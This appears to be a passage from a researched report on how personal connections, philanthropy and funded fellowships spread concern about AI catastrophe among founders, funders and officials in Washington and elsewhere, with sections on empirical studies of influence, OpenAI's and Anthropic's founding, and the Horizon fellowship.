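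The researchers counted a firm as connected if its executives had met Geithner in 2007 or 2008, if they sat on non-profit boards with him, or if the firm was based in New York City. All three measures gave similar results, although the New York one was weaker. The gains remained in comparisons of firms with similar size, profitability and debt, which makes it less likely that investors were simply pleased about a treasury secretary who would rescue big banks.

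Acemoglu and colleagues found no plausible evidence of corruption. They think investors expected Geithner to ask people he already knew for advice and to hire some of them, because he would have little time to look further. They contrast their result with a study of firms tied to Vice-President Dick Cheney, which estimated that those ties were worth nothing. On this account, American institutions normally limit what a personal connection can achieve, but they are less effective at this in an emergency.

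Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what Geithner did. A firm's shares could rise 12% on a rumour of favourable treatment that never came. Some evidence suggests that connected bankers also got information from government during the bailouts. Akin and co-authors found that share purchases by insiders at politically connected banks were associated with higher returns around the news of that bank's own bailout, but found no such relationship at unconnected banks. This suggests that some connected bankers knew more than the market did, but it does not show that they influenced anyone's decision.

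### Can a course change what judges decide?

Lobbying revenue and share prices are poor evidence of what officials believe. Judges are easier to study because they write down their reasons. The legal scholar Henry Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week economics course from 1976 to 1998. Business and conservative foundations paid much of the cost, which included a beachside hotel. The lecturers ranged from Milton Friedman to Paul Samuelson, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberal economists were mostly given uncontroversial topics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

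*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared judges who took the course in a given year with judges who took it earlier or later. It left out judges who never attended, because they already differed from those who did. The course was usually oversubscribed and admitted judges in the order they applied, so its organisers did not choose who came or when. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the trained judges are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases.

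After the course, appeal judges' use of economic language in their opinions rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. They became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment (the paper also gives this effect as 15%). Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. This increase was clearest for crimes unrelated to drugs, which fits the course's content, since Friedman favoured legalising drugs.

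This is the best available evidence that teaching ideas to powerful officials can change policy, because a ruling has legal force. The changes in language suggest that beliefs changed too, though law clerks draft many opinions. The result on regulation is less certain than it looks, because judges' votes had begun to move against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. Some judges may have enrolled because their views were already changing. Ash and colleagues found that this earlier trend disappeared in several alternative analyses, but they could not rule out that explanation. Their method also measures only short-run effects.

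According to a rough calculation in the paper, the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. Multiplying the lowest estimate of the effect, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who attended gives 2 points of a total rise of 20. But the 5 points come from cases about labour and regulation, and the course had no clear effect on other votes, so a tenth may be too high.

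It is also hard to separate the effect of the ideas taught from the effect of the people the judges met. The organisers kept sending judges material and invitations after the course, and Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. An earlier draft reported that judges who had not taken the course picked up economic language after sitting with colleagues who had. The later version found little evidence that the effects spread between judges. If that is right, the two-week course changed the judges who attended but had little effect on the colleagues they worked with.

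Supreme Court clerks are probably the closest parallel to fellows placed in government offices. A study by Adam Bonica and co-authors, which Ash and colleagues cite, found that changes in the political views of a justice's clerks sometimes shifted the justice's votes. But justices choose their own clerks, so selection is a more serious problem in that study than in a study of a course open to every judge.

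### Experiments with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, avoided the problem of selection by assigning information at random. Their first experiment involved 764 municipal officials in Brazil, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a study of a similar programme had found. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36. The researchers gave some officials the findings free so that curiosity would not distort the results.

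After learning a study's result, officials moved on average about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's. About a quarter did not move at all. Officials showed no sign of resisting bad news or giving extra weight to studies that confirmed their views. They trusted larger studies more, but by less than statistics would justify. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another, so under the paper's assumptions it deserved about 38 times as much weight relative to an official's existing belief, but officials gave it only about five times as much.

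The second experiment measured effects on policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters, which prompt people to pay their taxes on time. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points.

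The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The estimate also applies only to mayors who chose to attend. The average effect across everyone invited, including those who stayed away, was about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without any research might have worked as well.

Tax officials who worked for the mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about reminder letters more than a year later. The mayors had received a short printed summary that they could pass on, and it may have spread the belief more reliably than conversation would have.

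The five main studies support different parts of the claim that connections shape policy:

| Study | Access | Change of belief | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Yes, judged by lobbyists' revenue | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Yes, judged by the subjects lobbyists took up | Not measured | Not measured |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Investors expected it to matter | Not measured | Expected by investors, not observed |
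| Ash and colleagues | Came from an open course, not prior friendship | Likely, judged by language | Yes, in rulings and sentences |
| Hjort and colleagues | Arranged by the researchers | Yes | Yes, for one cheap policy |

No study in the table traces a belief from one friend to another and then into a law. The studies that best isolate personal ties do not measure policy, and those that do are more about teaching than friendship.

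### Process tracing

Even a perfectly measured average effect could not establish whether a particular conversation changed a law. To study single cases, political scientists use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking each link in the supposed chain against documents and testimony.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. If the evidence is missing, the claim is almost certainly false. Finding it adds only a little support, because many false claims would pass the same test. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly, since most true claims leave no such evidence.

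In a hypothetical case, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe pays for a fellow to work in a senator's office. The fellow writes a memo proposing that AI companies report serious incidents "within 72 hours of discovery". The senator later introduces a bill with the same phrase, and a journalist concludes that the foundation wrote the bill.

The first claim to test is that the fellow supplied the wording. One hoop test is whether the fellow joined the office before the phrase entered the draft. If the phrase was already there when the fellow joined, the claim fails. If the fellow did arrive first, that supports the claim only a little, because laws on data breaches already use 72-hour deadlines and a drafter could have copied the deadline from one of them.

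A smoking gun would have to rule out such a common source. One example would be a bill that repeats the memo's mistake of citing the wrong section of an existing law. Two people would seldom make the same unusual error independently, though they could easily choose the same deadline. An email from the senator's lawyer asking for the fellow's text would be equally strong evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how differently the two tests work. Suppose the journalist starts with a 25% probability that the fellow supplied the wording. The fellow's early arrival is certain if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, so it raises the probability only to about 32%. The copied error might have a 30% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Finding it raises the probability from 32% to about 93%. Not finding it lowers the probability to about 25%, where it started.

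Even at 93%, the journalist has shown only where a phrase came from. The senator may have wanted a reporting rule all along and accepted the fellow for that reason. To show that the fellow changed the policy, the journalist needs a new hoop test, such as checking whether the office lacked any similar plan before the fellow arrived. A smoking gun might be a dated note in which the senator rejects a reporting rule, followed by one in which the senator accepts it and cites the fellow's argument as the reason. Even then, the law changes only if the bill passes. The foundation's role needs separate evidence, because the office might have found a similar fellow without the grant.

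The same tests apply if an investor's wording turns up in an amendment that exempts small AI companies. In both cases the researcher should also test the main rival explanations, such as that a lobbyist sent the same text to several offices. Process tracing depends on surviving records, so if someone made the suggestion over dinner, a lack of direct proof is almost no evidence that the personal connection had no effect.

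### What carries over to AI policy

The findings on access probably apply to AI with little change. AI companies lobby the same Congress under the same rules, so a former aide to a powerful senator should be as valuable to them as to a drug company, and that value should fall when the senator leaves office. A network that depends on a few friendly officials could therefore lose much of its access when they leave, whether it wants stricter or looser rules.

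The Geithner study may fit AI policy even better than the lobbying studies. AI develops quickly, few officials understand it well, and presidents can do a good deal without new legislation, as Joe Biden did with an executive order in October 2023. Under these conditions, officials may rely on people they already know. But the 12% gain occurred during a financial panic, when the government was handing out hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be a mistake to expect an effect that large from an ordinary AI policy decision.

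The results on persuasion are harder to apply to AI policy. A mayor can send reminder letters cheaply and with few objections, and several randomised trials show that the letters work. Asking AI companies to use a standard form for reporting incidents is somewhat similar, but halting the development of advanced AI would be expensive, would need many governments to agree, and is not supported by any trials. Judges also have unusual freedom because they hold office for life and can act on a new idea in their next case, whereas a legislator who becomes convinced of a danger still needs a majority.

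Ash and colleagues suggest that judges found economics persuasive partly because it was a rigorous discipline whose teachers had academic reputations to protect. Technical research on AI safety might be persuasive for the same reasons, but forecasts of extinction and assurances that the risk is negligible probably would not be, because they lack an agreed method. The teachers also taught a general way of thinking instead of asking judges for particular rulings, and the course had effects in areas it barely covered, such as criminal sentencing. Funders on either side of the AI debate who pay to educate officials may therefore get results they did not plan.

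Lotteries could provide better evidence on how personal connections affect AI policy. Some fellowships and briefings for officials have more suitable applicants than places, and their organisers could fill the last places at random. Researchers could then compare the winners' and losers' beliefs, and later the bills and rules they worked on. With only a few dozen fellows a year, such a study would miss small effects, but it could detect an effect as large as the best-known critics and supporters of these programmes assume.

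## How did worry about AI catastrophe reach founders and funders?

The history of how founders and funders came to fear AI catastrophe depends on emails, sworn testimony, grant notices and people's memories. These records show fairly well who knew whom, but they are weaker evidence of who persuaded whom, because the people who heard about the risk were not chosen at random, and many had gone looking for others with the same interest.

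### From mailing lists to DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest organisation in the safety network, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff came to think that such a machine might wipe people out, and in 2005 they began working on the danger instead. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year.

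Bostrom and people from Yudkowsky's institute traded ideas for more than a decade on mailing lists that covered transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future, and many other subjects. Much of the discussion later moved to LessWrong, a shared blog that grew around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Only a minority of either institute's members had a background in technical AI research, and critics thought their concepts might not fit real systems. But some of their vocabulary lasted, including "alignment", which AI companies and governments now use routinely.

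Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's lead donor. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences where researchers and futurists met investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff take this account from a book by the journalist Cade Metz, who relied largely on interviews.

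Yudkowsky was a broker in Burt's sense, and the introduction he made led to funding. It probably changed nobody's mind about risk, since Legg had already discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis and Thiel was already funding research on them. Thiel has since become a critic of the safety network, which shows that an old donation is poor evidence of a donor's current beliefs.

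Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is a better example of a belief reaching someone new, because a stranger's essays convinced him before he had formed personal ties. By his own account, he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, found them convincing and arranged to meet him. He later invested in DeepMind and co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

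### Musk, Page and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and made the subject respectable to many people who had never read a forum post about it. In August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had already said in a television interview that June that he invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on a dangerous technology. The claim that the book first made him afraid of AI therefore fails a hoop test, though the book may have strengthened his fear. Much of the book also drew on ideas from the two institutes, so readers who had already heard those ideas in conversation were partly getting them from the same source again.

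People who thought the fear exaggerated also used private meetings. Metz reports that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with Facebook researchers, including Yann LeCun, but failed to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to do harm.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Tallinn attended, along with leading academic AI researchers. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for grants, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Some participants were probably worried before they arrived, but the conference let academics say so among respected peers, and the grants gave them money to work on the problem.

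Musk told a different story about that year when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. He said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk told the court, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

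Other people have reported that Page made similar remarks in private. Still, this account relies on Musk's memory of a conversation eleven years earlier, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015, when Musk had already been warning about AI in public for months. Page may have convinced Musk that Google could not be trusted, but he was not the source of Musk's fear of AI.

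Emails from the court case are better evidence because they date from the time. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees. Another early email from Altman, in Tech Emails' archive of trial exhibits, describes the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment".

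OpenAI launched that December, and personal ties supplied much of what it needed. Musk gave at least $38 million, and he testified that he was the only person involved whose calls Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would answer. Pretrial evidence also shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

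The founders soon came to fear one another as well. In 2017 co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they both worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla. Musk left in 2018. He later told the jury that AI must be kept away from people trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

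The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whose account of the founders' motives is right.

### How money carried the belief

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, about 70% of what it spent on technical AI safety that year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy wrote in the grant notice that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

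Those ties are unusually well documented because the funder published them. A foundation worried about AI had an obvious reason to want a seat at OpenAI, so the ties do not show that friendship decided the grant. But Karnofsky's views had changed. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised donors against funding it. By 2016 he wrote that he had come to see AI risk as much more important, after years of discussion with people in the safety network. Because both positions are public and dated, this is one of the clearest changes of mind among funders. Homophily does not fully explain it, because Karnofsky spent years talking to people he had disagreed with in print.

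A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, started in 2022 and closed within the year. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. Between February and August, the fund made named grants of $18.7 million for AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. FTX collapsed in November, and some recipients had to return money. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

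Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking enough care. Some of the founders had known each other since before either company existed. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities did the most good. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also pledged part of his income through Giving What We Can, though he now keeps his distance from effective altruism.

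Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, invested early and sat in on board meetings without a vote. Much of the company's early money came from people who already feared what AI companies might build, though ordinary venture capitalists might have backed it anyway.

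Belief in the danger led some people to build AI companies and others to fund them. Altman's email contains the usual argument for doing so, which is that if nobody can stop the technology, careful people should get there first. The founders of OpenAI distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders of Anthropic distrusted OpenAI. Each new company was meant to be a safer alternative, but it also added a competitor to the race. Moskovitz now seems to think the race is out of control. He told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

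### How large and how concentrated the field is

Funding for outside work on AI safety has been very small by the AI industry's standards. One independent tally of individual grants comes to about $764 million between 2005 and June 2026, including about $128 million for 2014 to 2019, $242 million for 2022 and 2023, and $335 million since the start of 2024. The tally leaves out AI companies' own safety research and any grant its compiler could not itemise. Part of the increase may reflect better records for recent years.

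Open Philanthropy dominated the early period. Its grant to OpenAI and its $55 million for a policy centre at Georgetown University together equalled two thirds of the 2014–2019 total. Moskovitz is still the biggest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety, according to the Times article that Jacobine reposted. Governments have also become large funders. Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia supplied at least 40% of the money in the whole tally, including about $233 million from Britain.

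The field is also small. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. A field of that size can fit into a few conferences and office buildings, and one funder's preferences can affect a large share of its jobs.

### Forums, houses and guest lists

New members often encounter the arguments on forums first, then meet other members through fellowships and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours, a charity that steers people towards work it considers high-impact. Some then share houses or offices with colleagues, so the same people often assess their work, recommend them for jobs and hear their doubts.

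This makes it easy to exchange ideas and hard to leave the group. It also encourages people to exchange conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Friends and colleagues ask one another for their "p(doom)", and a number is easier to pass on than an argument. Someone who raises their own figure after hearing a respected colleague's is doing roughly what people do in DeGroot's model, and may be counting one source several times.

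Who is invited to a gathering determines who hears whom. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
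| Year by which AGI is as likely as not | Median 2033 |
| Put at least a 50% chance on AGI by 2030 | 22% of respondents |
| Put at least a 50% chance on AGI by 2035 | 73% of respondents |

The survey defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The question about extinction also covered disempowerment and did not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war and anything else respondents had in mind. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

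The median is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety or to be invited to the event. A critic within the field complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, circulated memos by prominent people who held those ideas, and then surveyed the attendees. One organiser accepted that the event attracted people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos had less effect than the critic supposed, since many people probably answered before reading them.

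The answers on priorities are harder to explain by a shared fear of rogue machines, or by a network that only repeated Yudkowsky's original argument. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger of AI taking over by itself, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy.

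### Do founders believe what they say?

Founders who warn of AI catastrophe while building AI invite suspicion that their warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing.

Sun interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record, for about an hour each, and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea. Most, whatever their politics, expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. Some also thought the technology might kill everyone. They said they kept working on it because they were hopeful about what AI could do, thought someone would build it anyway, or wanted to be rich before a "permanent underclass" formed.

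A few influential people told Sun that they did not much care whether humans stayed in charge. One was more worried that "the monkeys" still would be. Musk says Page told him something similar, but Sun does not think the view is common inside the companies.

These interviews are evidence against the idea that the industry expresses alarm only in public. But they are stronger evidence of worry about jobs than about extinction, and Sun spoke more to researchers, some of them friends, than to founders. Because the conversations were off the record, nobody else can check them or count how many people said what.

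The 2015 emails are better evidence of what the founders themselves believed. Altman wrote to Musk about stopping AI months before OpenAI existed, when there was no product to advertise. He had also published a warning about superhuman machines that February. But Musk was a billionaire who was known to fear AI and might fund the project, so the email could also have been a sales pitch. A similar email to someone with no money and no interest in the subject would be stronger evidence that Altman was sincere.

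Altman's later statements fit the marketing explanation somewhat better. In 2015 he joked in public that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post about the future of AI did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as he learned more. He may also have found that fear helped recruit researchers in 2015 but later put off customers and regulators.

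Most heads of the largest technology companies, including Zuckerberg, Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, have played down the danger of extinction. If talking about it were good for business in general, more companies would do so. Mowshowitz, who himself takes the danger very seriously, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that sets out its business and risks for investors, mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible. Anthropic apparently did not expect talk of extinction to help sell shares. That weakens the marketing explanation, but it also shows that a company can adjust how much fear it expresses to suit its audience.

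Selection explains much of the rest. People who think AI could be the most important and dangerous invention in history have more reason to work on it than people who think it is a minor tool. Career advisers and fellowships also send worried graduates to AI companies. So an AI company's staff can be worried even if nobody there persuaded them. Selection can also reduce worry within the companies. Sun reports that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, which may keep cautious young people out of safety work and leave the companies with bolder recruits.

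The three explanations are compatible, and each fits a different part of the evidence. Sincere fear best explains why Tallinn and Karnofsky changed how they used their money, and it is the most likely explanation for the founders' views in 2015. Selection probably explains more about the founders' employees. Marketing best explains when founders mention the danger and when they leave it out.

### What Anthropic's flotation changed

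Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Until then, the network's wealth had depended heavily on Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but much more of it now consists of Anthropic shares.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that would exceed every grant in the 20-year tally. But the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Most of their shares are locked up for as long as a year.

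About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, through a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. Anthropic also controls a Public Benefit Fund that holds another 5% of its shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees have become millionaires on paper and that about 600 may hold more than $100 million each.

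Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard reports that charities that fight poverty or study wild animal welfare are also preparing for donations. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014, and its chief executive does not expect the organization to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" among the new donors. Funding for AI safety could therefore come from many more people, though a large share of them would have the same employer.

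Tallinn's early stake in Anthropic has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth without giving up power. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each keeps a say in how those votes are cast even with only 2% of their original shares. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

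## How did beliefs about AI risk reach officials in Washington, London and Beijing?

Before ChatGPT, officials who worried about an AI catastrophe could find it awkward to say so at work. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. Many doubted that governments could cope with a global catastrophe, and several expected reform only after a disaster.

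The subject also had an image problem. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation" because that was closer to terms officials already used. Another hoped that within a few years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". The same person thought lawmakers' lack of time might explain short-term policy as much as politics does, and compared them to single parents with three jobs.

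Several interviewees thought that a well-timed conversation could still make a difference, as long as political positions had not hardened. One person who worked to influence legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to ethics research as a result. The interviewee said the member did not really care about the issue or understand it. If the story is accurate, the policy changed without any change in the member's beliefs, but the story comes from the person who did the persuading. Nathan and Hyams also found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so their sample may include more people who took these risks seriously than a random sample of officials would.

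### How a funded fellowship works

American law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used this arrangement to start a fellowship for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and said that managing those effects was one of its top priorities. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of the fellowship in 2022, still runs it in much the same way.

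The process takes about a year. For the group starting work in 2027, applications closed on 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but do not need policy experience. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work in technology policy.

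In April and May, the fellows look for a host, which can be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Horizon introduces them to hosts and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows choose where to apply and hosts choose whom to accept. Most fellows get more than one offer. Starting in the summer, Horizon pays the fellows while the host directs their work. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, and fellows can apply to stay for a second term.

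Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that he wanted to pay enough that money would not put people off, but not so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

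The fellowship probably has its largest effect after it ends. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. A Horizon job advertisement says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 due to join them in 2026. That is a small number for the federal government, but few federal offices have many staff who understand AI. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator that recommends donating to Horizon, says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It judges Horizon by whether fellows find good posts and stay in public service, and does not measure whether policy improves.

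### What Politico found, and how Horizon replied

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the Horizon fellowship programme to wide attention. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for help with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that deal with AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside almost $3 million for the first group of fellows. It also funded several of the think tanks that took fellows, including the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology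 (CSET).

The critics in the article objected to both the network's ideas and the funding of congressional fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the network's concern "speculative science fiction". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought that fellows, whatever their beliefs, should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

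Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagreed about those risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while the programme still legally belonged to it. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Most of the congressional offices that responded said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that senators made their own decisions.

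Horizon's claim about screening is probably true in a narrow sense, but a programme can end up with like-minded people without rejecting anyone for their beliefs, because people who share the funder's interests are more likely to apply. The 2021 call asked for people with an interest in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, or with relevant experience or expertise. According to an August 2022 document that Politico found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but did not require them to hold any particular worldview.

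Horizon's political leaning has since become harder to identify. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation. In 2026 Horizon ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Harvard FAS Career Services (2026). Other foundations besides Open Philanthropy have funded Horizon, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund Open Philanthropy, remained very important to it. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an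 independent organisation.

The evidence for ties between the safety network and congressional offices is therefore very good. There is much less evidence that fellows changed what senators thought, and almost none that they changed a law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, which Congress did not pass. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a 2025 bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks was also a critic of China, so he had an obvious reason to propose the bill without Horizon's help.

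### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations pay for fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has done so for decades. In 2023 it added a small group of AI specialists with backing from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. These companies build or sell the technology that Congress was considering regulating, so their financial interest was more direct than Open Philanthropy's. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work.

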